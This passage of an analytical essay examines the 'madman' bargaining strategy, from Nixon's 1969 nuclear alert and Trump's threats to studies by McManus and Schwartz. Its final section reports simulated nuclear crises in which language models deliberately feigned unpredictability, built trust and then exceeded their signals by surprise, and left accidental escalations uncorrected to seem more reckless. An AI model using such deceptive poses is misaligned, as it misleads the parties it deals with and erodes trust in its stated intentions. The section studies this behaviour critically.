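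The White House did not fully control what its forces did either. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes commanders who resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously than the president intended, to suit their own organisations' interests. Wheeler, for instance, dropped the shadowing of Soviet freighters to save money until Kissinger and Haig insisted on it. He also wrote to Laird on 6 November that he could not measure the test's success because its objectives were unknown.

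In Schelling's example, the person who rocks the boat gains because the other passenger can see that it might capsize. Nixon's alert created a real risk of disaster, but he gained little from it because the Soviets could not clearly see that risk or what would end it.

### The mining and bombing of 1972

Nixon carried out much of the Duck Hook plan in 1972. That spring, North Vietnam launched a large invasion of the South, known as the Easter Offensive. On 25 April, Nixon told Kissinger that he was interested in using a nuclear bomb, which he thought would have a powerful psychological effect and kill fewer civilians than bombing the dikes. Kissinger and others had misgivings, and Nixon settled for leaving the threat implied. In May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, he mined Haiphong and began heavy bombing of the North, but the Soviet leaders received him anyway.

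In October, Hanoi dropped its demand that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office before a ceasefire, and Kissinger and Hanoi's chief negotiator, Le Duc Tho, agreed on a draft treaty. Thieu rejected the draft, mainly because it let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. Kissinger asked for changes, and the talks broke down in mid-December. American B-52s then bombed Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 to 29 December, killing more than 1,600 civilians by North Vietnam's count. Talks resumed in January, and the parties signed an agreement on the 27th.

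Defenders of the bombing point out that Hanoi returned to the talks and signed within a month, and that it had dropped its demand for Thieu's removal only after a summer of mines and air attacks. Critics reply that the January terms differed little from October's and still let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, which was Thieu's main objection. John Negroponte, an aide to Kissinger, later joked that the United States had bombed the North Vietnamese into accepting American concessions. On this view, the bombing mostly reassured Thieu, who signed after Nixon promised to retaliate if Hanoi broke the agreement and threatened to go ahead without him if he refused.

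The critics have the better case about December, because comparing the two texts shows that the bombing gained little. October is harder to judge. Hanoi's offensive had stalled by then, partly because of American air power over the South, so the mining of Haiphong cannot fully explain Hanoi's concessions. Hanoi may also have judged that it could safely leave Thieu in office for a while if its troops stayed in the South. Kissinger seems to have seen the bargain similarly. In August, he told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for "a year or two", and in 1974 he said he had thought the agreement "might be a two-year thing". South Vietnam fell in April 1975, a little over two years after the agreement was signed.

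None of this is good evidence about the madman strategy, whichever side of the dispute is right. In 1969, Nixon wanted concessions without having to attack, but in 1972 he attacked, and a sane, predictable president could have mined the same harbour. The nuclear hint came closest to feigning madness. On 4 December 1972, Le Duc Tho told Kissinger that Hanoi sometimes thought the United States would use atomic weapons, because it remembered that Nixon had proposed using them when he was vice president. He added that if his generation did not achieve its goal, its children would continue the struggle. A negotiator would have reason to say this whether or not he meant it, but North Vietnam had already fought on through years of bombing.

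### The case for the strategy

Nixon and Kissinger believed that their threats had opened the door to the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s, according to Suri, whom the blog elemming2 (2008) quotes in *The Nixon-Kissinger Madman Plan On Vietnam*. Formal arms talks did open in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, less than three weeks after the alert ended. But the two governments had been moving towards talks since Johnson's presidency, and nobody has found Soviet evidence that the alert made a difference. Suri says that the alert may have scared the Soviets but that it failed on the most obvious level.

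A better defence is that nobody tested the strategy properly. Nixon threatened a terrible blow by 1 November and then cancelled it, and the alert was a late substitute. If he had carried out the planned attack, Duck Hook, on schedule, his next threat might have worked without another attack. But the main attraction of the pose is that it might win concessions without fighting, and a threatener who has to attack first loses that advantage. Laird also doubted that the attack would work. On 8 October, he passed on a CIA analysis that Hanoi could live on its reserves and on imports by land, and he warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days.

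Cancelling the attack probably did harm. Hanoi had received a secret ultimatum with a precise date, and when that date passed without an attack, it had more reason to ignore later deadlines.

### Why the threats failed in 1969

Secrecy made the threats easy to abandon. Schelling's house buyer is believable because the seller knows he will lose a bet if he raises his offer. Nixon made his threats in private and hid the alert from the American public, who learned of it only in the 1980s, so he could back down without political damage at home. He had good reason to hide the alert, since making it public would have enlarged the protests he feared.

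The alert was also ambiguous. More than forty years later, State Department historians with access to the secret files still could not establish its purpose. A Soviet analyst in 1969 saw only unusual ship and aircraft activity and had to guess whether it concerned Vietnam, China or nothing. Even an analyst who guessed correctly would not have known how much pressure Nixon wanted put on Hanoi.

Domestic opposition limited what Nixon could do. Hanoi could follow the demonstrations and the open debates in Congress, and judge whether he was free to escalate. A leader who seems unstable can still fail to make a credible threat if opponents think that his colleagues or voters will stop him.

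North Vietnam also cared more about the outcome, which raised its critical risk in Ellsberg's formula. Suppose Hanoi's leaders would lose 80 units by giving up the South and 100 in a massive attack. They should then hold out unless they think an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. If they would lose only 10 by giving up the South, the threshold would be 10 per cent. Nixon may have aimed at Moscow in the hope that it would lose less by giving way. But Hanoi was fighting for its own goals, and it isn't clear that the Soviets could have made it stop.

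### How much one case can show

The events of 1969 refute the claim that a nuclear power can frighten a weaker opponent into concessions just by hinting that its leader may lose control. They also show that a leader can raise the risk of an accident without making his threat more believable.

We can't tell which of the four weaknesses mattered most, because all four were present at once. If Nixon had made the alert public, for example, Hanoi might have taken it more seriously or might have refused anyway. The events of 1972 don't settle the question either, because by then Nixon had moved from threats to bombing, Hanoi's army had suffered heavy losses, and the Americans were asking for less.

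One president's failure is also weak evidence of how often the strategy works. Historians know this case in detail because Haldeman wrote about it and the American government released thousands of pages of secret papers. A threat that worked quietly might have left no such record, and the government that gave in would have had good reason to hide that it did so out of fear. Historians' accounts still largely lack the Soviet and North Vietnamese records that could show what leaders there thought in October 1969.

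## Do leaders and negotiators who seem mad or volatile win better terms?

Nixon's failure is only one case. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, tested whether seeming mad helps leaders around the world, including those who had not meant to seem mad. After the article appeared online in 2019, she found an error in one variable, each state's share of a pair's combined military strength, and published a correction with new figures for all her main results.

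### Leaders the press called crazy

Rivals respond to what they believe about a leader, so McManus measured leaders' reputations for madness rather than their actual mental health. She counted how often news reports applied words such as "crazy", "insane" and "irrational" to each leader in each year. Most leaders scored zero. Among the rest, she classed the top 15 per cent as having a "strong" reputation for madness and the others as having a "slight" one.

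Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Il and Robert Mugabe all had strong reputations for madness in some years, as one would expect. But Tony Blair and the Australian prime minister John Howard each spent nine years in the slight category, so a slight reputation may mean little more than having angry critics. Abdalá Bucaram of Ecuador had the highest score for a single year. His own congress removed him in 1997 for "mental incapacity", a domestic dispute that probably frightened few foreign governments.

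McManus first asked whether rivals leave such leaders alone. Each of her 62,384 observations pairs a possible attacker with a possible target in one year and records whether the attacker started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force. Leaders with strong reputations were much more likely to be targeted. The average chance of a dispute in the data was 0.7 per cent. For a pair of states otherwise at that average, her corrected coefficients imply a chance of about 6 per cent if the target's leader had a strong reputation and 1.1 per cent if the leader had a slight one.

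The result for strong reputations held up when McManus dropped American news sources, changed the cutoffs or averaged reputations over ten years. It is less certain what the result means. Journalists may call a leader mad because a war with him is already likely, and although McManus used the previous year's reputation and allowed for recent disputes, these precautions can't fully rule this out. Also, few leaders have strong reputations, and 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the estimates involve Saddam Hussein.

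Her second test measured how often the target answered with a military move of its own in 759 disputes that had already begun. Targets did so 42 per cent of the time overall, but the coefficients imply a rate of about 59 per cent when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. This finding is less reliable, because such leaders started only around 15 of the disputes and the effect disappears when reputations are averaged over five or ten years.

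A slight reputation for madness had no clear effect overall, but it helped leaders whose countries held less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. For a state with a fifth of the capabilities, the corrected coefficients imply that the reputation lowers the chance of resistance from 42 per cent to about 15 per cent. This result must rest on few cases, since leaders with a slight reputation for madness started only about 90 disputes, and the side that starts a dispute is usually the stronger one. In the first test, the reputation also attracted more attacks the weaker the leader's country was.

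Neither test measures the terms leaders won. A target that doesn't fight back may still concede nothing, so even the favourable result shows only that some leaders met less resistance.

### Believable threats and unbelievable promises

McManus thinks a reputation for madness backfires because a mad leader can't credibly promise peace, an idea she restates in a later talk (CEIBS abstract, *Crazy Like a Fox*). Perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong.

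The version of Ellsberg's formula that allows for a broken promise shows how a little madness could help while a lot hurts. Suppose A gets 60 units if it defies B and B does not carry out the threat, 50 if it gives in and B leaves it alone, and 0 if B carries out the threat. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| B's reputation for madness | Chance that B punishes a refusal | Chance that B attacks even if A gives in | Chance of punishment needed to move A | A's reply |
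|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 17% | Refuses |
| Slight | 20% | 2% | 18% | Gives in |
| Strong | 30% | 20% | 33% | Refuses |

A strong reputation for madness triples the credibility of B's threat, but A still refuses to give in because it expects to suffer too often afterward. Military power makes this worse because a strong state can make new demands at any time. This fits McManus's finding that madness did the most harm in a crisis when the mad leader's country was the stronger one.

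McManus's four types of madness follow the same reasoning and combine two distinctions. The first, discussed earlier with the poses, is between a leader with extreme preferences and one who doesn't weigh consequences at all. The second is between madness limited to one issue or situation, which she calls situational, and madness that affects everything a leader does, which she calls dispositional. She illustrates each type with a leader whose adversaries saw him that way.

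| | Extreme preferences | Doesn't weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis |
| **Dispositional** | Saddam Hussein | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus argues that situational extreme preferences, meaning extreme preferences about a particular issue, help most, and only in bargaining over that issue. In 1938, Hitler seemed ready to fight over the German-speaking Sudetenland whatever it cost, and Britain and France let him take it from Czechoslovakia. They could do so because they believed it was his last territorial demand. If they had thought him equally extreme about everything, they would have expected a concession only to strengthen him for the next demand.

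Hitler's advantage didn't last. He occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain then promised to defend Poland, and his next demand led to war. His example also shows that the most useful kind of madness is hard to fake, since the leader has to seem reckless about one thing and dependable about everything else. McManus cautions that other factors affected all four outcomes, so the cases make her argument plausible but don't prove it.

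Besides resisting or giving in, a threatened state can sign a nonaggression pact. McManus's scores also help to predict which states do so. Between 1986 and 2010, the yearly chance that two states signed a pact was about 0.2 per cent when neither leader had a reputation for madness and about 1 per cent when one of them had a strong reputation for it. A slight reputation made little difference. The effect was weaker when the leader with the reputation was far away or when the threatened state had more allies.

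The other side usually gives up little by signing such a pact, though it might look like a prize for the mad leader, who becomes less isolated and seems mad about one issue rather than about everything. Poland signed a pact with Hitler in 1934 and turned to Britain for protection in 1939. Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam Hussein in 1989, then joined the coalition against him after he invaded Kuwait the next year.

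### What people concede to a madman in a survey

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, is somewhat more favorable to the madman strategy than McManus. He ran five survey experiments, in which he described a situation to many people, changed one detail at random and compared their answers. Perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but hurt them significantly with their own public. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the strategy than most earlier research had found, but he thinks the harm at home may erode the gains abroad.

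Voters who dislike having an unstable leader may replace him or limit what he can do, and a foreign government that expects this has less reason to fear him. The antiwar protests of 1969 may have weakened Nixon's threats in the same way.

The two sets of findings can both be right because they measure different things. In an experiment, the researcher decides who reads about a mad leader, so a difference in the answers must come from the description. In McManus's data, a leader's reputation is mixed up with his record, his enemies and his country's position. Schwartz's evidence is therefore better for judging whether madness itself frightens people.

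McManus's evidence shows better than surveys do how governments act on their fear. Survey respondents risk nothing by resisting or conceding. The questions also leave out what happens later, when a government that gave in still has to deal with the same leader the following year but has had time to rearm or find allies.

Selection could also explain some of the gap. If rivals often give in to a leader who seems mad before any shots or threats, McManus's 759 disputes leave out those successes. She estimated a model that accounts for how disputes arise, and a strong reputation for madness still increased resistance, but no model can recover concessions that went unrecorded.

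How mad a leader seems probably matters as well. A reader told in one sentence that a leader is erratic may picture someone like McManus's slightly mad leaders, who sometimes did well, rather than someone like Saddam Hussein, who had a long record of invasions.

### Anger in the laboratory

The best evidence that volatility wins better terms comes from experiments on ordinary negotiators. As McManus notes, psychologists have found that showing anger can win concessions. Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens (2006), in *Get Mad and Get More than Even*, found that anger worked only when the other side had poor alternatives to a deal. The option to leave discouraged obstinate demands for a similar reason.

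Sinaceur and colleagues (2013), in *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable*, compared steady anger with changing moods. In their first experiment, pairs negotiated face to face after one member had either acted angry or switched between anger and happiness. In the second, participants received messages from a simulated opponent, and in the third they read about a negotiator who wavered between anger and disappointment. In all three experiments, participants conceded more to the changeable opponent. In the second and third, they also felt less control over what would happen when facing that opponent, which may explain why they conceded more.

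All of this involves anger that the other side accepts as real. In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben van Kleef (2013) studied negotiators who showed anger they didn't feel. Counterparts trusted these negotiators less and demanded more from them than from negotiators who showed no emotion. Negotiators who made themselves feel angry before showing it seemed tougher, and their counterparts demanded less.

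This makes feigned madness less likely to work. A good actor might still succeed, and a leader on television has more control over what others see than a negotiator across a table. But a government that fears a leader is mad will have its intelligence officers look for signs of acting.

The experiments also leave out most of what hurt the leaders in McManus's data. The sums are small, the bargaining ends with the session, and nobody can form an alliance or strike first, so the experiments resemble a one-off sale more than a rivalry between states. The closest evidence from diplomacy is Seanon Wong's study of the Berlin crisis, cited by McManus, which found that anger can influence a crisis when it comes from a usually stoic leader. Like situational madness, such anger stands out because the leader doesn't behave that way all the time.

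### Trump and North Korea

During his first campaign, Donald Trump often stressed that he was willing to be a little crazy and a little unpredictable, according to Foreign Policy's *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work* (2025). In March 2016, he told the *New York Times* that "we need unpredictability".

North Korea was the first serious test. In 2017, it tested long-range missiles and a powerful nuclear device, and Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". In January 2018, he boasted on Twitter that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's. In March, he joked at a Washington dinner that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim's problem. The two men met in Singapore that June, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader.

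McManus reports that in February 2019 Trump noted that people had called his approach crazy. Trump claimed that it had brought North Korea to the table and that nobody else could have done so. About two weeks later, his second summit with Kim, in Hanoi, ended without an agreement, and North Korea kept its weapons.

The threats may have helped bring about the meetings, though Kim had other reasons to talk. Sanctions were hurting his economy, South Korea's new president wanted better relations, and North Korea had announced in November 2017 that its nuclear force was complete, which gave him something to bargain with. A summit with an American president was also a prize his father and grandfather had sought. It is clearer what Trump won. He got a pause in long-range missile and nuclear tests and a vague promise to work towards denuclearisation, and Kim gave up no weapons.

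Trump used the pose on an ally too. According to Axios, he told officials who were renegotiating a trade agreement with South Korea to say of him, "This guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute." The revised agreement of 2018 limited South Korean steel exports and kept an American tariff on pickup trucks for 20 more years, although South Korea sold no pickup trucks in the United States at the time. These concessions were real but small, and they are weak evidence that seeming mad works, because a sane president could also have left the agreement without losing much.

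### Tariffs, Greenland and Iran

In his second term, Trump made larger threats and changed them more often. *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work* (Talmadge and Seitz, 2025) describes a trade policy that swung wildly over several months as he paused tariffs and then reimposed them. Japan and the European Union gave ground in July 2025, accepting 15 per cent tariffs on most of their exports, higher than before but lower than he had threatened. China retaliated with tariffs and export controls of its own, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October.

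A simpler explanation than madness for the difference between these outcomes is that a threatener gets more from a party with poor alternatives to a deal, whether or not he seems mad. Japan and the European Union depend on the United States for defence as well as trade, while China controlled materials that American factories needed.

Latham (2026), in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, finds that Trump gained no lasting leverage in the other crises he examines. Trump's threats over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, strained NATO without producing compliance. Trump pressured Iran, including with military strikes, without making clear where the escalation would end. India responded to tariff threats by moving closer to China, and Russia took his ambiguous signals about Ukraine as permission to keep fighting. Latham wrote in January. By late March, the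 United States was at war with Iran, and an Associated Press headline in *Fortune* described Iran charging a toll, in yuan, on oil sold through the Strait of Hormuz. If the threats were meant to make Iran yield without a war, they failed.

Defenders of the strategy point instead to wars that didn't happen. Fair Observer's *Is Trump Just Pretending to Be Mad* (2026) discusses the journalist Janan Ganesh's observation that Trump is the only American president elected this century under whom Russia has not launched a foreign invasion. This could easily be chance. Russia launched three such invasions between January 2001 and April 2026, in 2008, 2014 and 2022, and Trump was in office for a little over five of those 25 years. If the invasions had been timed at random, there would be about an even chance that none happened while he was in office. Russia also continued its war in Ukraine after he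 returned to office.

Scholars disagree about whether Trump's behaviour is a strategy. *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (Center for the National Interest, 2026) discusses a book by James Boys, who treats Nixon and Trump as presidents who used unpredictability as a weapon. Boys argues that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, but at enormous risk. The Bulwark's review of the book, *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman*, says in its title and subtitle that the country used to have pretended irrationality and now has the real thing.

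O'Neill (2025), a former CIA executive, argues in *Trump's foreign policy is proving to be unpredictable, muddled and dangerous* that Nixon's team knew what it wanted and used unpredictability on purpose, while Trump's policy is muddled. He adds that experienced cabinet members sometimes steadied it in Trump's first term. O'Neill overstates how clear Nixon's team was about its aims, since Nixon's top general could not say what the 1969 alert was for. But his point matters for bargaining, because a rival can't comply with a demand that keeps changing.

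In *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, published by LSE in January 2017, McManus wrote that a leader who only seems mad may gain something, but that true madness is likely to cause strategic errors. She could not tell which applied to Trump. His record still doesn't settle the question, since either a skilled actor or a truly volatile man could have imposed the same tariffs.

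### Announcing the act

Nixon wanted his aides to talk about his temper as though they were letting a secret slip. Trump has talked about his unpredictability on television, at rallies and in newspaper interviews. After Axios printed his instruction about South Korea, anyone in Seoul could read that he had told his negotiators to call him "so crazy."

A rival who knows that volatility is a tactic learns less from seeing it. Suppose that one leader in 50 is truly volatile and always behaves erratically, while an ordinary leader does so one time in 20. After an outburst, a rival should put the chance that the leader is truly volatile at about 29 per cent. If ordinary leaders are known to fake outbursts and do so half the time, the same outburst justifies a chance of only 4 per cent. (The numbers are illustrative.)

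Repeating the strategy also weakens it. Talmadge and Seitz argue in Lawfare that leaders struggle to persuade anyone that they are truly mad, because reputations form early in a leader's time in office and only consistently erratic behaviour, with complete disregard for costs, is likely to convince foreign observers. A leader who escalates and then backs down shows that he cares about costs. Latham adds that each retreat makes the next outburst easier to predict, and that unpredictability becomes less effective once everyone expects it.

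In a tariff dispute, a 4 per cent chance that the president is mad adds almost nothing to his threat. A nuclear threat can work even if the rival thinks madness far less likely, so a leader may frighten a rival with one even after announcing that his madness is an act.

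## Do AI models use the madman pose, and does it pay them?

AI models can write out their reasons before every move, so their intentions are easier to study than Nixon's in 1969, which historians have to infer from scattered notes and memoirs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. He didn't instruct any of them to feign madness, though he gave one of the two leaders an erratic character. Gemini described unpredictability as a deliberate strategy more often than the other two models did, and it won the fewest games.

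### How the simulation worked

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a race for scarce minerals, a test of one side's loyalty to its allies, and a crisis in which each leader believed the other was about to launch a nuclear strike. One player was President Alpha, a cautious leader with the larger nuclear arsenal. The other was Premier Beta, who had the larger army and was described in the briefing as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

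Every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, declared what it intended to do, and then chose an action. Payne calls the declaration a signal, and it didn't have to match the action. Players chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne ranked the options on a hidden scale from −95 to 1,000, with the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon at 450.

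Both actions took effect at the same time. The player whose action ranked higher gained territory, and the wider the gap, the more it gained. A player that got five points ahead won outright. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead on territory then won. Payne also gave any action at the nuclear levels a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into one up to three steps higher, and only the player who had the accident knew it was an accident.

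### Unpredictability as a stated strategy

Gemini reasoned about unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, Claude in 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 0 per cent (rounded figures). Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". In his essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne compares this with Nixon's strategy.

The clearest case of a feigned attitude to risk came from a game Gemini played against a copy of itself. After an accident pushed one of its moves higher than it intended, Gemini reasoned that the other side now thought it "more risk-prone than I actually am", and decided to use the mistake to secure its gains. GPT-5.2 also wrote at least once that an accident had opened a "madman" window.

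These statements may not be the real causes of the moves. Payne had each model write its assessment before it chose a move, so the assessment couldn't be an excuse invented afterwards. But GPT-5.2 often described its position accurately and then made a move that didn't follow from the description.

Gemini was unpredictable in practice too. Its actions matched its signals half the time, compared with about three quarters for the other two.

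| Model | Turns with unpredictability as a strategy | Actions that matched signals | Signals opponents rated highly credible | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 29% | 50% | 21% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude | 14% | 72% | 51% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 52% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

When Gemini departed from a signal, it did less than it had announced about as often as it did more (26 and 24 per cent of turns). This kind of unpredictability doesn't strengthen a threat, because a victim will think punishment less likely if the threatener often does less than it announced. Gemini also seldom told its opponents how to avoid being hurt, and a victim that doesn't know what the threatener wants can't protect itself by complying. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude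 34, which leaves about ten for Gemini.

### Did the pose pay?

Gemini won 4 of its 12 games against other models, Claude won 8 and GPT-5.2 won 6. This is weak evidence that the pose hurts, because a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of 12 about one time in five. Gemini also lost five of its six games against Claude but won three of six against GPT-5.2, which hardly considered the pose.

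Gemini was also the worst forecaster of the three, which could account for its defeats. Its predictions of its opponents' actions were off by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2. In one game it dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 attacked. With the same forecasts, Gemini might still have lost that game even if it had seemed sane.

Threats of every kind rarely made opponents back down. Payne found that opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 per cent of 268 actions at the nuclear levels, most of which were signals and deployments rather than attacks. For battlefield use, he gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another, while his essay gives 25 per cent. Gemini's nuclear attacks led to de-escalation in one of nine cases. These rates are hard to judge because Payne gives no comparable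 figure for conventional moves.

De-escalation here meant only a less violent move. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest option they chose was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices.

The rules make this less surprising. If a player cares only about winning, and giving in means losing, it loses as much by giving in as by being destroyed. Its critical risk in Ellsberg's formula is then 100 per cent, and no threat should make it give in, whether the threatener seems mad or not. The scenarios encouraged players to think this way. One told them that backing down would make their allies defect, and another that defeat would end their government and lead to its leaders being imprisoned or executed.

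Payne's territory score was also zero-sum. One side gained exactly what the other lost, so no division of territory could have raised both players' scores. Fighting destroyed troops and weapons, but these losses counted only through their effect on later turns. In the running example, by contrast, A and B can both do better than the contest because it destroys 20 units. The tournament therefore tested whether seeming mad helps to win a contest, not whether it helps to get better terms in a bargain.

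### Reliable at first, then surprising

Claude did best by building trust and then exploiting it. At low levels, below 200 on the scale, its action matched its signal 84 per cent of the time. Its action exceeded its signal 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent of the time above 500. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, and then threatened to destroy the other side's cities.

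Opponents could see a record of Claude's recent signals and actions but failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's overshooting to poor self-control. Payne thinks Claude overshot on purpose and GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto its rival.

The contrast between low and high levels is probably somewhat exaggerated. Payne sorted moves by the action Claude took, so any move that went well beyond its signal was likely to land in a higher group. The accidents also pushed some moves up, but their rate was at most 15 per cent, too low to explain most of the overshooting. Across all levels, Claude exceeded its signals in 18 per cent of turns, against 24 per cent for Gemini and 10 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude was also much less likely than Gemini to fall short of its signals.

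Schelling analysed threats, and a victim can yield only to a threat it has heard. Claude instead did more than it had announced, which is a surprise attack. Surprise brought immediate gains in this simulation because the player with the higher action took territory before the other could respond. In a negotiation, the other side has to sign an agreement, and it would have good reason to refuse if it had just been deceived.

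It isn't clear that signals could have frightened opponents in time to affect their choices. Payne describes signals in one appendix as a way for players to communicate within a turn, but writes in another that opponents saw a signal only on the following turn. If the second description is right, opponents learned what a player had announced and what it had done at the same time, so the signal couldn't affect their choice in the turn it was about. It could still build a reputation or carry a threat about later turns.

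### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, usually after responding to attacks with restraint. Opponents rated it as credible, but they believed it would hold back, so they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900, and it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of those without.

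In the scenario where each regime was fighting to survive, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for most of the game and then launched a nuclear attack on turn 19. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for not following through. His data also fit a simpler reading, that GPT-5.2 announced what it was going to do and Gemini didn't believe it. GPT-5.2 signalled several battlefield nuclear strikes that turn and chose exactly that, and an accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

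GPT-5.2 had good reason to escalate at the end even if it wasn't trying to seem mad. In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and noted that it had no later turn in which to recover, so it used a nuclear weapon and won. If a player values every kind of defeat at zero, even a 10 per cent chance of winning is better than certain defeat, whether the player is risk-averse or risk-neutral. The opponent also can't retaliate on the final turn.

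A rival that inferred GPT-5.2's attitude to risk from its earlier restraint would therefore have been badly wrong, much as a party's small bets are a poor guide to how it would treat a very large one. Deadlines may not be the only cause, though. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate them from the scenarios they belonged to, and in two of the four deadline scenarios the players were told that they faced destruction.

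### How much came from the briefing and the rules?

Some of Gemini's talk about unpredictability came from the character Payne wrote. Premier Beta's profile gave his decision style as "Intuitive with bravado", and Gemini wrote of using its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool. Claude did something similar when it played Beta against itself, referring to "my unpredictable reputation". Payne lists this remark among his examples of Gemini's reasoning, but his own footnote attributes it to Claude.

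The briefing affected opponents too. It told whoever played Alpha that the other leader's predictability was low and his appetite for risk "dangerously high". GPT-5.2 later described Gemini as erratic, with a "dangerously high risk tolerance". Payne writes that the models' judgements of one another emerged organically, but this one repeats the briefing. An opponent who already expects an erratic leader learns little from erratic behaviour, just as a rival learns less from an outburst once the leader has announced that he is putting on an act.

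Payne replies to the general charge of priming that every model played both sides and kept its own style in each. That is a reasonable defence of the broad differences between the models, but it doesn't settle whether priming explains the madman pose, because he reports the rates of 29, 14 and 0 per cent by model and not by role. The idea of profiting from an accident, at least, didn't depend on Beta's profile, since Gemini and GPT-5.2 were both playing Alpha when it appeared in their reasoning.

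An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the games. There were 46 accidents among roughly 650 choices, so about 7 per cent of actions looked more reckless than the player had intended. None of the models ever told the other side that an accident was unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider it, and they treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate. A party that leaves such a false impression uncorrected is using a pose that takes no effort to start.

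*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post written with the help of AI models, also objects that players earned no points for keeping the peace. It adds that Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with a newer version months before the other two models came out. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the results describe how particular systems behaved at one time. Payne says that 21 games are enough to show the main patterns but not to establish all of them with statistical confidence.

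### Other simulated crises

Before Payne's tournament, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some models justified their moves by the need to deter rivals or strike first. The study measured escalation but not whether the models gained anything by it.

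League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, then got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after Red got new battlefield nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

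League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the text models learn from, which they consider heavily weighted towards coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson say they have too few runs to decide between these explanations. Their game also let players make up their own moves, while Payne's offered a menu, and they don't know which difference between the games mattered. They add that running more games with the same model wouldn't remove a bias present in every run.

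In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay reports calmer results from hundreds of runs of simulated conflicts, including a war over Taiwan. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the conflicts most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. Keay gives no figures in the article, and he had given his model doctrine, historical cases and a procedure for weighing escalation against restraint. Neither he nor League and Dawson report whether any player gained by seeming unstable.

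Some evidence suggests that the three models' styles extend beyond nuclear games. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier tested older models from the same companies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for it, and Anthropic's adapted. This pattern is similar to the one in the nuclear games. But a player can exploit a trusting opponent without seeming mad, so the finding is better evidence of the models' temperaments than of their use of the pose.

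### Bargaining over prices and shares

Negotiation experiments are closer to the problem of dividing a stake, because both sides can gain from a deal. In 2024, Federico Bianchi and colleagues published NegotiationArena, a set of games in which language models haggle over a price, trade resources or split a sum. A model that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by about 20 per cent when bargaining against GPT-4, then a leading model.

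Begging for a deal is the reverse of feigning risk neutrality. It reveals a fear of breakdown, so under the Nash solution the party that begs should get less. If it got more, the likely reason is that GPT-4 conceded more in response to distress, as a sympathetic person might. An opponent seeking only to raise its own payoff would have used the plea to push the price further in its favour. A model that gives way to pleading might also give way to threats, but the 20 per cent result doesn't test that.

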